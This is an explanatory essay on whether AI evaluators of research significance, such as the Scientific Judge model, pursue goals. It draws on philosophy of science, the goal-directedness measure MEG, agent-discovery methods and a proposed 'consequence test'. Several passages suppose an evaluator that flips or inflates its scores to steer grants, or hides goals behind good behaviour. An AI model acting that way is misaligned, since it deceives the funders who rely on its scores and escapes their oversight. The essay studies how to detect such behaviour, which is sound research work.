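# Is a learned evaluator of research significance itself a goal-directed agent?

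## What does a learned evaluator of significance compute?

A learned evaluator of research significance is a machine-learning model that takes in a research question, idea or paper and estimates how much it matters. Some evaluators score each item, and others compare two items and pick the one that matters more. Developers train a model on many pieces of past research, along with some record of how people received each one, and adjust it until its outputs agree with the record. Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learning Individual Scientific Taste with Privileged Hindsight Distillation* that language models can now produce research directions in bulk. This makes it more important to decide which directions deserve the work, which is the practical motive for building evaluators.

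A learned evaluator of significance may only estimate significance, as a thermometer measures temperature, or it may also pursue significant results, as an ambitious scientist does. Unlike a thermometer, it learns from data about what people value, and its scores can determine which research gets funded. Some developers also train it by rewarding correct judgments, a method that others use to train AI agents. Whether it pursues significant results depends on what exactly it computes.

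A foundation might have money for ten projects and a list of four hundred candidate questions, such as whether a cheap water filter still works after a year of use, how bacteria survive the winter in Antarctic ice, and whether a conjecture about prime numbers holds. The generator, which may be a group of researchers or a language model, writes the questions. The evaluator gives each question a score. The selector then uses the scores to pick ten, and it may be a programme officer who reads them sceptically or a few lines of code that take the ten highest. One language model could fill all of these roles inside a single product, which makes it easy to credit the evaluator with something the selector did. If all ten grants go to cancer research, the cause may be the scores, a list dominated by cancer questions, or a rule in the selector's code.

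### Whose standards?

In *Science, Truth, and Democracy* (2001), the philosopher Philip Kitcher attacked the idea that a question's importance can be read off the question itself, without reference to people. The foundation would be relying on that idea if it built an instrument that left people out. The book's opening chapter, *Unacceptable Images*, recalls two American funding decisions. Molecular biologists persuaded Congress to pay for the Human Genome Project. At about the same time, a group of eminent physicists asked for roughly ten times as much to build the superconducting supercollider, a particle accelerator, and got nothing. The physicists wanted to know what matter is ultimately made of. By Kitcher's account, the politicians judged other demands more urgent. The two sides could disagree about whether the experiment was worth the money even if neither was wrong about any fact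 of physics.

On one rival view, importance belongs to the subject matter itself. A review of the book in American Scientist attributes to the physicist Richard Feynman the idea that a problem is important if its solution throws unexpected light on other problems. The philosopher P.D. Magnus (2008) argues in *Regarding scientific significance* that leading to further discoveries only counts if those discoveries matter, which raises the original question again. A truth that helps someone catalogue trivia, for example, leads to plenty of further truths and is still trivial. Counting truths doesn't help either, because most lines of inquiry could yield infinitely many. We can say that knowing more is better than knowing strictly less, but one real theory almost never includes everything another tells us, and the rule doesn't measure how much the extra knowledge is worth.

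Kitcher's alternative traces significance back through chains of reasons. In Magnus's example, physicians studied how syphilis cases varied with climate and season before anyone had found the bacillus, because a pattern might hint at the cause, and the cause might suggest a treatment. Once researchers found the bacillus, the climate question stopped mattering, though its answer was as true as ever. Kitcher draws such dependencies as a "significance graph", in which arrows join questions, claims and pieces of equipment, and a question inherits significance along the arrows that point to it. Some chains start from practical needs such as health. Others start from what Kitcher calls natural curiosity, such as wanting to know what dinosaurs were like, which comes partly from human capacities and partly from culture.

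A chemist's account of a molecule is right or wrong regardless of what anyone cares about, and Kitcher considers it absurd to suggest otherwise. People's interests affect which molecules they choose to study.

Philosophers have criticized Kitcher's account. Magnus thinks it relies heavily on curiosity, which Kitcher barely analyses. Brown (2010), in *Genuine Problems and the Significance of Science*, would replace the account with one built on the problem-solving theories of Charles Peirce and John Dewey. The philosophers Bishop and Trout hold that truths about the structure of the world have intrinsic value whether or not they have practical benefits, although Magnus finds no argument in their work that this value is objective. Even if they are right, developers have no record of objective importance to train an evaluator on. The available records all come from people who cited, reviewed,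 funded or ignored research, so a learned evaluator ends up modelling people's standards whether or not significance is objective. For the purpose of understanding these models, significance is how much a question or result matters by the standards of some group.

Significance has to be specified relative to a date as well as a group. In a later chapter, *Organizing Inquiry*, Kitcher observes that standards of significance change between the day people choose a project and the day its results arrive, so the value they assign in retrospect may differ radically from the value they expected. Magnus notes that a significance graph also leaves open how much each project matters compared with the others and how to combine the interests of people who care about different things. Kitcher addresses this with an imagined deliberation in which citizens learn about one another's preferences, experts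 tell them which projects would serve those preferences, and everyone votes. He does not expect anyone to hold it. Developers of evaluators instead use a record of what a community actually did, which is far easier to obtain.

### How Scientific Judge works

Tong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Learn Scientific Taste*, built an evaluator of this kind and called it Scientific Judge. They begin with a definition. For a paper *p*, let *c*ₜ(*p*) be the number of new citations it receives in year *t* after publication. Its potential impact is the sum of the expected values over all future years:

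*I*(*p*) = E[*c*₁(*p*)] + E[*c*₂(*p*)] + E[*c*₃(*p*)] + …

That sum might grow without limit, so they subtract the second paper's running total from the first's, and rank the first paper higher if the difference tends to a positive number or to infinity. An evaluator's skill is the share of pairs in which it selects the paper with the larger *I*.

Nobody can observe *I*, because it refers to expectations about an endless future, so training needs a measurable proxy label. Tong and colleagues used the citations that papers had collected by the time they assembled the data. Of 2.9 million papers on arXiv, a public preprint server, they found citation counts for 2.3 million and kept the 2.1 million that had appeared through 2024. Raw counts favour older papers and fields with long reference lists. To reduce both biases, they paired papers from the same subcategory with similar publication dates.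 They kept a pair only if the counts differed by at least 8 and by at least 30% of the larger count. For example, papers with 40 and 25 citations qualify, but papers with 40 and 30 do not, because the gap is only 25%. This left 720,341 pairs, of which 598,426, or 83%, come from physics.

For each pair of papers, the Judge receives the titles, abstracts and publication dates, and an instruction to "determine which paper has a higher citation count". The instruction does not contain the word "significance". The Judge writes out its reasoning and ends with A or B. In one example, the papers were released a week apart in July 2025, one on a training algorithm for language models and the other on generating training data. The Judge's written reasoning covered publication dates, topic, practical relevance and citation momentum, and favoured the algorithm paper on the grounds that optimization methods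 stay useful longer than data pipelines. The algorithm paper did have more citations.

Training adjusts the model by reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely. The model produces eight answers for each pair of papers. An answer earns 1 if it names the more cited paper and 0 otherwise, whatever the quality of the reasoning before it. Training then subtracts the average reward of the eight from each answer's reward and divides by their spread. If six of the eight are right, the adjusted reward is a little over 0.5 for each right answer and below −1.5 for each wrong one. If all eight are right, the model learns nothing from that pair. A penalty also keeps the model close to its starting version. The citation counts were fixed before training began, so no answer could alter them. Whether reinforcement learning might still give a model goals of its own is a separate issue.

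### What the accuracy figures measure

Tong and colleagues tested the Judge on 1,000 pairs of papers it had not seen in training. They showed it each pair twice, reversing the order the second time, and counted a pair as correct only if both answers were right. Under this rule, a model that always answers "A" scores zero, and independent coin tosses would score 25%. Their most accurate Judge starts from Qwen3-30B, an open language model with 30 billion parameters. The table gives its accuracy before and after training.

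| Test | Pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main test, citations | 1,000 | 69.7% | 82.7% |
| Papers from 2025, citations | 904 | 71.7% | 83.1% |
| Peer-review scores at ICLR, a machine-learning conference | 611 | 76.8% | 88.5% |
| Altmetric scores (online attention) | 599 | 78.1% | 86.3% |
| Biology preprints, citations | 160 | 65.0% | 70.6% |

GPT-5.4 Thinking, a general-purpose OpenAI model without this training, scored 81.6% on the main test. The Judge scored only 1.1 percentage points higher, a difference about the size of the sampling error, and in computer science GPT-5.4 Thinking did better, with 87.5% to the Judge's 83.5%. Much of the ability to predict what researchers will cite therefore seems to come from general training on text.

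The Judge has learned to use information in a paper's title and abstract that helps predict how a community will receive the work. The 2025 results suggest that it did not simply memorise the citation counts of well-known papers. Training raised its accuracy from 69.6% to 81.4% even on papers that appeared after the public release of Qwen3-30B, which the starting model cannot have been trained on. The Judge also does more than recognise famous authors. Tong and colleagues built 541 pairs of papers by the same computer scientist from the same quarter of a year, and another 245 pairs on closely similar topics. Training improved accuracy on these pairs by 8 to 12 percentage points.

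The tests leave out close calls, but a foundation with ten grants needs help choosing between the tenth and eleventh questions on its list. The papers in each main-test pair differ by at least 32 citations and by at least half the larger count, and the peer-review pairs come from the top and bottom tenth of submissions. The tests also use abstracts, which usually report findings, while a candidate question has none yet. Accuracy on papers may therefore overstate accuracy on questions, and Tong and colleagues do not measure by how much.

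Another problem is the label, which is based on citations. Tong and colleagues concede that some papers gather few citations at first and become influential much later, and that matching by field and date cannot remove every bias in citation data. Kitcher's point about groups reveals a deeper problem. Citations reflect what researchers found useful for writing more papers, and don't measure how much a water filter helps the villagers who drink from it. If the foundation cares about those villagers, a well-trained Judge could correctly predict few citations for the filter question and still serve the foundation badly by ranking it low.

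The improvements on review scores and online attention weaken this point a little, since the Judge had trained on neither. Tong and colleagues interpret them as evidence of a transferable component of scientific taste. A simpler possible explanation is that work on fashionable topics with confident abstracts does well on all of these measures. Their results do not distinguish between the two explanations, but they do support describing the Judge as a decent estimator of which of two papers other researchers will cite more.

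### One community, many tastes

Averages also hide disagreement within the community. Fan and colleagues asked seven researchers in quantum algorithms to compare pairs of proposals. They used 15 comparisons from each person to adapt a model and 10 more to test it. Two of the researchers made opposite choices on the same pairs, although the system's ratings for qualities such as novelty, depth and generality were the same for both, so they weighed those qualities differently. The evidence for this disagreement is stronger than the evidence that adapting the model helped. On a scale where 1 is perfect and confident choices count for more, the adapted model scored 0.693, against 0.680 for the version that knew only population-level preferences. That gap is equivalent to roughly one of the 70 test comparisons. When Fan and colleagues used Scientific Judge as the population-level starting point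 instead, the adapted model scored 0.644.

For the foundation, this means the evaluator's score always depends on a choice of whose taste to predict. If one board member prizes conceptual novelty and another prizes wide usefulness, each could have an accurate evaluator, and the two evaluators would score the grants differently.

Predicting a community's verdicts is also a different skill from proposing what that community goes on to do. In *IdeaTaste*, Zhong, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested the second skill by having six language models write more than 90,000 proposals based on the literature of four research areas up to the end of 2025. They then compared the proposals with the papers that researchers published in 2026. The proposals' similarity to these papers was about 26% of the papers' similarity to one another in the literature cited, and 18% in the ideas. The proposals matched the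 papers much more closely on which problems to study than on how to tackle them.

A proposal that doesn't match a human paper may simply be original, so Zhong and colleagues had eleven reviewers score 192 documents without knowing which came from a model. The model's proposals scored 4 points out of 100 lower than the human papers on presentation and 20 points lower on expected success, and those that resembled no human paper scored lowest. These results don't contradict the Judge's 83%, because picking the better of two abstracts is easier than writing a good one. They do show why the evaluator and the generator need separate names, even when a developer uses one to train the other. Tong and colleagues, for example, used the Judge's verdicts to train a generator called Scientific Thinker.

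Suppose the foundation's evaluator ranks the water-filter question near the top of the list. The evaluator might be predicting what people would call significant, in which case it scores the question highly because the question resembles others that the relevant people have valued. Or it might be trying to bring about significant results, in which case it scores the question highly because a high score will get the filter study funded. Benchmark accuracy can't show which description is correct, because a model of either kind could name the more cited paper equally often on a test where its answers change nothing in the world.

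## What would make an evaluator a goal-directed agent?

Philosophers and computer scientists have proposed several tests for whether a system pursues an outcome. Their results conflict, so it helps to apply them all to the same model. Suppose the foundation adopts Scientific Judge, from Tong and colleagues, and uses it to compare candidate questions two at a time.

### Explaining behaviour by desires

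The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed that we may attribute beliefs and desires to a system whenever doing so helps us predict its behavior, an approach he called the intentional stance. For example, it is far easier to predict a chess program's next move by assuming it is trying to win and looking for a good move than by tracing currents through a chip. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) describes the stance as one of several levels of explanation, which we use when a system is too complex to explain by its physics or its design.

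The stance applies too easily to settle whether the Judge is a goal-directed agent. If we credit the Judge with a desire to name the more cited paper, and with good beliefs about which one that is, we predict its answers on about 83% of the test pairs. Once the foundation is awarding grants, we could also credit the Judge with a desire for the better question to get the grant and a belief that naming a question brings this about, but our predictions would be the same. We predict its answers equally well if we say only that training rewarded the model for matching citation records, so it gives answers that match them.

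An observer who knows an animal's motives can work out its beliefs from what it does, and *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) lists feeding, fleeing, fighting and mating as reasonable guesses in most situations. This is harder with language models because researchers still dispute which drives they have, if any. A model that only converses also lacks a clear line between acting and talking. If someone calls a bridge safe but takes a longer route to avoid it, the detour is better evidence of what they believe than the statement. The Judge only ever answers A or B, so we have no separate actions to compare with its answers.

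### Putting a number on it

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) turns Dennett's idea into a measure called maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). A system has high MEG toward a goal if assuming that it pursues that goal predicts its choices much better than random guessing does.

Their example is a mouse that sees a piece of cheese either to its left or to its right and then moves one way or the other. Its supposed goal gives it a utility *U* of +1 for reaching the cheese and −1 for missing it. To find out what the hypothesis predicts, we need a model of a cheese-seeking mouse, and we shouldn't assume that such a mouse never makes mistakes. MacDermott and colleagues therefore consider every level of competence. For each level they take the behaviour that achieves it and is otherwise as random as possible. When there is a single choice to make, the probability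 of choosing *d* after seeing *s* is

*p*ᵦ(*d* | *s*) = exp(*β* · E[*U* | *d*, *s*]) / Σ exp(*β* · E[*U* | *d*′, *s*])

where the sum runs over all the available choices *d*′. The number *β* stands for competence. At *β* = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as *β* grows it makes the better choice more and more reliably. A negative *β* describes a mouse that avoids the cheese. MEG is the predictive advantage over a random guess at whichever *β* fits best:

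MEG = max over *β* of E[ln *p*ᵦ(*D* | *S*) − ln(1/*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of choices, and the average is over the system's actual observations and actions. For a system that makes many decisions, the definition adds up the advantage over all of them. The unit is the nat because the logarithms are natural.

Suppose the mouse goes toward the cheese 80% of the time. The best-fitting *β* is ln 2, and the average log-probability of the mouse's moves is −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so MEG is 0.19 nats. A mouse that always went toward the cheese would have the maximum MEG, ln 2 (about 0.69 nats).

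The same calculation works for the Judge. The cheese becomes the correct answer, and the move becomes the verdict. With an accuracy of 82.7%, the best-fitting model also gets 82.7% right, so the average log-probability is

0.827 × ln 0.827 + 0.173 × ln 0.173 = −0.46

Subtracting −0.69 gives 0.23 nats of goal-directedness toward "the verdict is correct".

That figure involves two simplifications. It assumes the Judge observes the correct answer, as the mouse observes the cheese, but the Judge is given titles, abstracts and dates, which leave some doubt. It also uses 82.7% as the accuracy of a single verdict, but that percentage counts a pair as right only if the Judge got it right in both orders. Single-verdict accuracy must be at least that high, so 0.23 is, if anything, a little low.

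The Judge's MEG toward a different goal, "the more significant question gets the grant", is exactly 0 on Tong and colleagues' benchmark, because no money depends on the answers. MacDermott and colleagues prove that MEG is 0 for any goal that depends only on outcomes a system cannot affect. All behaviours serve such a goal equally well, so knowing the goal does not help us predict the behaviour.

The foundation then adds a line of code that funds whichever question wins the comparison. Suppose the Judge picks the more significant question as accurately as it picks the more significant paper. The more significant question now gets the grant exactly when the verdict is right, so MEG toward that outcome rises from 0 to 0.23, even though the Judge hasn't changed. If a programme officer reverses one verdict in three at random, each verdict affects the outcome less, but a larger *β* compensates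 for this in the formula. MEG stays at 0.23 and drops to 0 only if the grant stops depending on the verdict.

MEG behaves like this because it measures what MacDermott and colleagues describe as the amount of evidence for a goal-directed policy over a purely random one. The foundation instead wants to distinguish a model that pursues good outcomes from one that is merely accurate. As long as accurate verdicts lead to good outcomes, both models would behave identically, so the foundation can't tell them apart by observing them only in that setting.

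### Paying the loser

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines agents as systems that would adapt their behaviour if their actions influenced the world differently. A firm that sets its prices to maximise profit is an agent by this definition, because it would change them on learning that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not, since it wouldn't adjust if someone widened the pipe.

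They also use the example of a mouse, which moves on ice and sometimes slips the wrong way. Suppose the ice becomes so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side opposite the one it heads for. A mouse that is after the cheese and has learned about the ice should now head away from the cheese, while one that simply walks toward the smell of cheese will keep doing so and usually miss it.

The foundation can do the same thing to the Judge by announcing that the loser of each comparison will get the money. This is a consequence test: change what follows from a score, keep the evidence about the candidate fixed, and see whether the score changes. Take the comparison between the water-filter question and the one about bacteria in Antarctic ice, and suppose that the filter question matters more by the foundation's standards. A mere evaluator would still name the filter question, because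 nothing it has learned bears on how much the question matters. A model that gives its verdicts in order to get significant questions funded, which we can call a pursuer, would name the bacteria so that the money goes to the filter. Over many pairs, the two models would come apart like this:

| | Mere evaluator: verdict correct | Mere evaluator: better question gets the grant | Pursuer: verdict correct | Pursuer: better question gets the grant |
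|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winner gets the money | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% | 82.7% |
| Loser gets the money | 82.7% | 17.3% | 17.3% | 82.7% |

We would miss even this difference if we looked only at the size of MEG. MacDermott and colleagues note that a policy which reliably defeats a goal gets the same score as one which reliably achieves it, since the goal predicts both equally well. Every cell in the table therefore corresponds to 0.23 nats. MacDermott and colleagues also mention a signed version of the measure. When the loser gets the money, this version would give the mere evaluator −0.23 toward funding the better question and the pursuer +0.23. It's simpler to check whether the verdicts flipped.

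An evaluator that gives numerical scores can shift its judgment more subtly than by flipping a verdict. Suppose it scores questions out of ten, the foundation funds everything above 8, and the filter question deserves a 7. A pursuer might give the question a 9 when the score decides funding and a 7 when the foundation only wants scores for its archive. That gap would be the same kind of evidence as a flipped verdict, though harder to notice in a single case.

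The test works only if the grant cannot change what the evaluator is estimating. Suppose the foundation asks which question will lead to more citations over the next five years. A grant will itself produce papers and citations, so an honest forecaster should take the funding rule into account, and its verdict could change even if it has no interest in who gets the grant. The foundation would do better to ask which question its board considers more important today. The wording of the request also has to stay the same, because a model that interprets the announcement as an invitation to choose the recipient may change its answer just to comply.

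An unchanged verdict can also mislead, because the model may have failed to work out what the new rule implies. The foundation should therefore also tell the model to give whichever answer gets the better question funded. If the model can't do this when told to, its failure to do it unprompted is little evidence about its goals. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, raise this problem for behavioural tests in general. They also raise a worse one, that a system with hidden goals might behave well because good behaviour serves those goals. Theorists have shown that experimenters who can redesign a system's environment can in principle identify its goal. But the proof assumes, among other things, that the system sees everything relevant and always maximises its utility, and Arghal and colleagues doubt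 that language models meet these conditions.

Their own experiment comes close to a consequence test. A language model had to steer through a small grid to a goal square. When a locked door blocked the way, it picked up the key in every run. When they removed the door, so the key was useless, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its mistaken moves went toward the key. The model's behavior toward the key therefore depended mostly, but not entirely, on what the key did. Removing the door also changed the model's input, so the comparison isn't perfectly controlled. Still, the experiment suggests that real results will be a matter of degree, and that the foundation should measure how often verdicts change for no reason before it draws conclusions from those that change with the money.

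### A fixed model and the process that made it

By Kenton and colleagues' definition, a thermostat alone is not an agent, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the thermostat will carry on as before and make the room colder. Designers who knew about the rewiring, however, would have built a different thermostat. Kenton and colleagues say the same of models trained by reinforcement learning. Once developers finish training and freeze the model's parameters, the model generally won't adapt to a change in the effects of its actions, though the training process would have.

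The Judge is a frozen model of this kind. Its standard prompt doesn't mention funding, so if the foundation reversed its funding rule, the Judge could not detect the change. It would therefore pass the consequence test trivially, as the thermostat would.

Retraining would make no difference in this case either, because the citation counts are already fixed. If the foundation starts paying losers and someone then trains a new Judge on the same records, the rewards will be the same, and so will the model, apart from random variation. The training process would adapt to a change in the labels, so a model rewarded for naming the less cited paper would learn to do that. In Kenton and colleagues' sense, the training process aims at agreement with the record. This argument would not apply to a training process whose rewards depended on what happened after each verdict.

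Freezing a language model's parameters doesn't settle whether it is an agent, though. Kenton and colleagues' method reliably classifies humans as agents, partly because we can tell a person that the consequences of an action have changed. We can tell a language model too, by adding a sentence to its prompt. Its fixed parameters determine a response to every possible prompt, and its response to "the loser gets the money" may differ from its response to "the winner gets the money". The consequence test is worth running on the Judge because the Judge can read such a sentence. A simpler evaluator that took only a list of numbers about each paper could not be told that the consequences had changed.

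Distinguishing the model from its makers also helps show where a bias comes from. Suppose the foundation's director wants to fund cancer research and trains an evaluator on labels that she has tilted toward cancer. The evaluator might then rate cancer questions too highly under every funding rule, including one that sends the money elsewhere. Its estimates would be wrong, but the goal of funding cancer research would be the director's. If the rule changed, she would notice and build a new evaluator, much as the designers would build a new thermostat. Kenton and colleagues consider it an important insight that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

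### Does accuracy count as a goal?

Kenton and colleagues apply their method to a common reinforcement learning design that resembles the foundation's setup. A critic estimates how much reward each available action would bring, and an actor chooses actions based on those estimates. The method classifies both as agents. The actor's utility is the critic's estimate for the action it takes, while the critic's utility rises as its estimate gets closer to the actual reward. The critic would revise its estimates if actions began to lead to different results, which is enough to meet the definition.

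By this standard, a pure estimator can be an agent with accuracy as its goal. A weather service can be one too, because it would change its forecasting methods if the climate changed. The consequence test is stricter because it changes only what follows from the estimate and keeps the evidence and the correct answer fixed. An estimator that only tracks the facts would therefore give the same estimate.

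A definition that excludes accuracy comes from LawZero, an organisation that is trying to build a highly intelligent AI system without goals of its own. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, in *The Scientist AI*, its overview of the project, hold that agency rests on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code.
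- Goal-directedness is the capacity to prefer some outcomes in the world to others, all else being equal, and to favour behaviour that leads to them.
- Intelligence is the efficient acquisition and use of knowledge, including memory and the ability to reason.

A system is an agent to the extent that it has intelligence, goals and affordances. On their account, removing any one of these substantially reduces the danger. Even a brilliant system with strong goals can't affect anything if it has no affordances. A system with vast affordances but no goals has no reason to use them for one end rather than another.

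The Judge is fairly intelligent, at least about research papers. Its affordances are close to the scale's, since it can only write some reasoning and a letter. The letter affects where money goes only if the selector acts on it.

Fornasiere and colleagues count a chess engine as goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. They do not count a classifier trained by log-likelihood, a standard method that scores a model by the probability it gave to what actually happened, though they say that doubling the weight on one class would give the classifier a preference. The Judge's task looks like the classifier's, because it has to match a record. But Fornasiere and colleagues warn that instruction tuning and reinforcement learning can easily make a language model goal-directed, and the Judge has had both, as its starting model was already instruction-tuned. LawZero's remedy, called consequence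 invariance, is to keep any information about the effects of predictions out of training.

MEG toward correct verdicts is therefore 0.23, and one method treats an accurate critic as an agent, but under another definition accurate prediction involves no goal at all. Much of the disagreement is about what counts as an outcome. Whether a verdict is correct depends on how it compares with a record that already exists, so nothing else in the world has to change for it to be correct. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that their measure is not very informative when the supposed goal is too close to the system's own output. In the extreme case, every system that always responds in the same way has maximal MEG toward its own actions, so they see little point in computing a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it writes.

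The foundation is worried about more distant outcomes, such as who gets the money and which studies take place, so it makes sense to call an evaluator goal-directed toward an outcome only if it gives its scores because of their effects on that outcome, so that different effects would lead to different scores. A model can be very strongly directed toward accuracy without meeting this condition.

### The case against measuring goals

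Rajcic and Søgaard think nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively from a system's behaviour or its internals. They argue that a measurement shows how well a particular model of agents fits a system, and that anyone who looks for intentions will find some.

Their main objection to relying on behaviour is that goals have no natural level of detail. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or an end to its hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or claim it for later. Each description fits what we have seen, and anyone can invent a more specific one. The foundation would face the same problem with an evaluator that flipped its verdicts. The evaluator might be trying to fund significant research, research that will collect citations, or whatever pleases the board.

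Experiments by MacDermott and colleagues illustrate the difficulty. They enlarged the goal region of a simulated agent in a grid from one square to four in each direction. MEG toward the official goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, although the agent behaved optimally throughout. When they instead searched for the goal that best explained its behaviour, MEG stayed between 32 and 36. The agent always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a narrower goal than the official one explained its path better.

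Rajcic and Søgaard also object to how MEG handles cases where nothing a system does makes any difference. In a maze without cheese, every path is equally good, so a mouse that wanders about is behaving optimally, yet MEG gives it a score of 0. They point out that 0 is the highest score any mouse could get there, so it doesn't show that the mouse has no interest in cheese. I see no problem with this reading of the score, and it applies to the Judge too. The Judge scored 0 on the benchmark because there was no money in it, and a system that pursued money would have scored the same.

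The mouse in these examples is also alone in the maze. Rajcic and Søgaard add a second mouse, so each mouse's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. If one heads away from the cheese, the other has to decide whether the first is bluffing or has a poor sense of smell. The calculations soon become unmanageable. An evaluator would face a similar problem if applicants rewrote their questions to suit its scores while it adjusted its scores in response.

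They don't think looking inside the system is enough either. Two systems can pursue the same goal through different internal workings, and part of a goal may lie outside the system. For example, a mouse may seek cheese but represent it only as something yellow. To illustrate the first point, they trained up to 1,000 small neural networks, each on one of two tasks, and trained another model to identify each network's task from its raw parameters. That model did no better than chance.

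That result is weaker than it looks. Raw parameters are hard to search, because reordering a network's units changes the list of parameters without changing what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard acknowledge that the second model may be at fault. Arghal and colleagues instead examined the activity inside their grid-walking model as it worked, and recovered a rough map showing the model's position and the goal square, along with some of its planned moves. However, they had told the model its goal, and finding a goal square on an internal map is very different from determining whether an evaluator cares who gets a grant.

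Rajcic and Søgaard accept that these measures can be useful in practice, provided that researchers state their assumptions and use the measures in suitable settings. They also recommend watching how systems behave in realistic simulations. The consequence test fits that advice fairly well. If an evaluator reverses 40% of its verdicts when the foundation starts paying losers, and 2% when the foundation merely rewords the announcement, those percentages don't depend on a theory of what goals really are. They also matter to the foundation in practice, because they show that it can't take the verdicts at face value.

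Further changes can narrow down what the evaluator is responding to. Kenton and colleagues distinguish what an agent values for its own sake from what it values as a means by cutting the link between the means and the end. For example, the foundation could announce that the winning team will receive its grant but never carry out the study. An evaluator that valued grants only because they lead to results should then lose interest in who wins, while one that valued the grants themselves should not.

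No test fully solves the grain problem, because each one covers only the outcomes someone thought to vary. MacDermott and colleagues likewise warn that MEG can be misleadingly low when a system is pursuing something nobody measured. An evaluator that ignored every change in the funding rule might still bias its scores to get a particular result into the newspapers, and the foundation would find out only by changing what reaches the newspapers.

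## Does judging a question significant involve wanting it answered?

People who call a question important usually want someone to answer it. If anything that could judge a question important also wanted it answered, an accurate evaluator would have a goal no matter how its developers trained it. Philosophers have long argued about how judgment relates to motivation, mostly in the case of moral judgments, but their arguments apply to research too.

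### The shopper and the detective

In her 1957 book *Intention*, the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe describes a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down what he buys. The two lists could match word for word. If the shopper's list has coffee on it and he comes home with tea, the mistake is in what he bought, and he can't correct it by editing the list. If the detective wrote "coffee" when the man bought tea, the mistake is in the record. Philosophers now call this a difference in direction of fit. A belief should match the world, as the detective's record should, while a desire is more like the shopping list, because its owner tries to make the world match it.

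In *The Humean Theory of Motivation* (1987), Michael Smith uses this idea to defend David Hume's view that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. He argues that a reason can move you only if you have a goal, that having a goal means being in a state the world has to fit, and that only desires are states of that kind. He later distinguished beliefs from desires by what they do. A belief that the filter study has funding tends to disappear when you read the rejection letter, while a desire for it to have funding tends to survive the letter and may lead you to appeal.

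The Judge's verdicts have the direction of fit of a belief. When it prefers a paper with 25 citations to one with 40, training corrects the model rather than the citation counts. Anscombe also distinguishes a forecast from an expression of intention by how the speaker would justify it. A forecaster who says "the filter study will get funded" points to the board's past decisions, while a chair who intends to fund it explains why it is worth doing. In its written reasoning, the Judge justifies its verdicts as a forecaster would, by appealing to publication dates and citation momentum.

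A ranking's direction of fit can change when someone else starts using it. The evaluator's ranking of four hundred questions is a record of what the board values, and it is wrong if it doesn't match those values. Once a programme officer starts awarding grants from it, she is using it as a guide to action, and if she forgets the third question, the mistake is hers. The evaluator has done nothing new, but its output now works like a statement of what someone wants.

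Sobel and Copp (2001), in *Against direction of fit accounts of belief and desire*, doubt that Smith's description separates the two states. Their character Fred sees black clouds and admits it looks like rain, but remains certain it won't rain. His belief survives contrary evidence, as a desire is meant to. Sue supports the 49ers only while they are winning, so her desire for them to win disappears when they are losing, much as a belief is meant to disappear when the evidence is against it. Smith could reply that evidence removes a belief only if the person accepts the evidence as accurate. But accepting it is itself a belief, so his account would assume the distinction it is supposed to explain.

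An evaluator that kept rating the filter question highly after reading that the board disliked it might therefore be a poor estimator, like Fred, and have no desire. The other half of Smith's description is more useful here because it concerns whether a state disposes its owner to bring something about, which is what the consequence test checks for.

### Could the belief be the desire?

Hume's opponents can reply that believing something to be good is already a way of wanting it. David Lewis attacked this idea in *Desire as Belief* (1988). In one of his examples, you would love to have Neiss as a colleague and would rather avoid Meane, but you reluctantly vote to hire Meane because you believe that would be better overall. A belief about what is good seems to have overruled your desires. Lewis answers that you wanted to hire the best candidate all along, and that this desire can move you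 to act even though it is cold and unenthusiastic.

Lewis also tried to prove the rival view wrong, which meant making it precise. Let *A* be the statement that the filter study takes place, and *G* the statement that it would be good if it did. According to the desire-as-belief thesis, a rational board member always has

*V*(*A*) = *C*(*G*)

where *V*(*A*) is how much she wants the study to take place and *C*(*G*) is how strongly she believes that it would be good, both on a scale from 0 to 1.

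The proof also assumes that she follows standard decision theory. She values the study by averaging over the ways it could turn out, weighting each by its probability if the study takes place. Learning that it will take place therefore leaves *V*(*A*) unchanged, an assumption known as Invariance. When she learns something, she drops the possibilities it rules out and raises the probabilities of the rest in proportion.

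Suppose she learns that the study will go ahead. Her desire is still *V*(*A*), and her belief that it is good becomes *C*(*G* | *A*), the probability she previously gave to *G* on the assumption that *A* was true. If the thesis holds both before and after the news, then

*C*(*G* | *A*) = *V*(*A*) = *C*(*G*)

So her opinion about whether the study would be good must be independent of whether it happens, whatever else she learns. Ordinary evidence can break that independence. Suppose she starts with these probabilities:

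| | It would be good | It would not be good |
|---|---|---|
| Study takes place | 0.3 | 0.2 |
| Study does not take place | 0.3 | 0.2 |

At this point *C*(*G*) and *C*(*G* | *A*) are both 0.6. A colleague then tells her only that the bottom right cell is ruled out. The remaining cells add up to 0.8, so *C*(*G*) rises to 0.6/0.8, or 0.75. But *C*(*G* | *A*) is still 0.3/0.5, or 0.6, because the colleague told her nothing about how the study would turn out if it took place. The thesis requires the two to be equal, so it fails.

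Broome (1991), in *Desire, belief and expectation*, replies that Hume's followers and opponents should both accept a different thesis: a rational person wants things to the degree that she expects them to be good. In the example, the expected goodness of the study, given that it takes place, is 0.6 both before and after the colleague speaks. This thesis is consistent with decision theory, and neither side needs the one that Lewis refuted.

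In *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, Bradley and Stefánsson instead argue against one of Lewis's assumptions, Invariance, which they say conflicts with the standard formulation of the decision theory he used. In that formulation, how much you want something is how welcome the news of it would be, and something you already know is not news. They still refute some versions of the desire-as-belief thesis without using Invariance.

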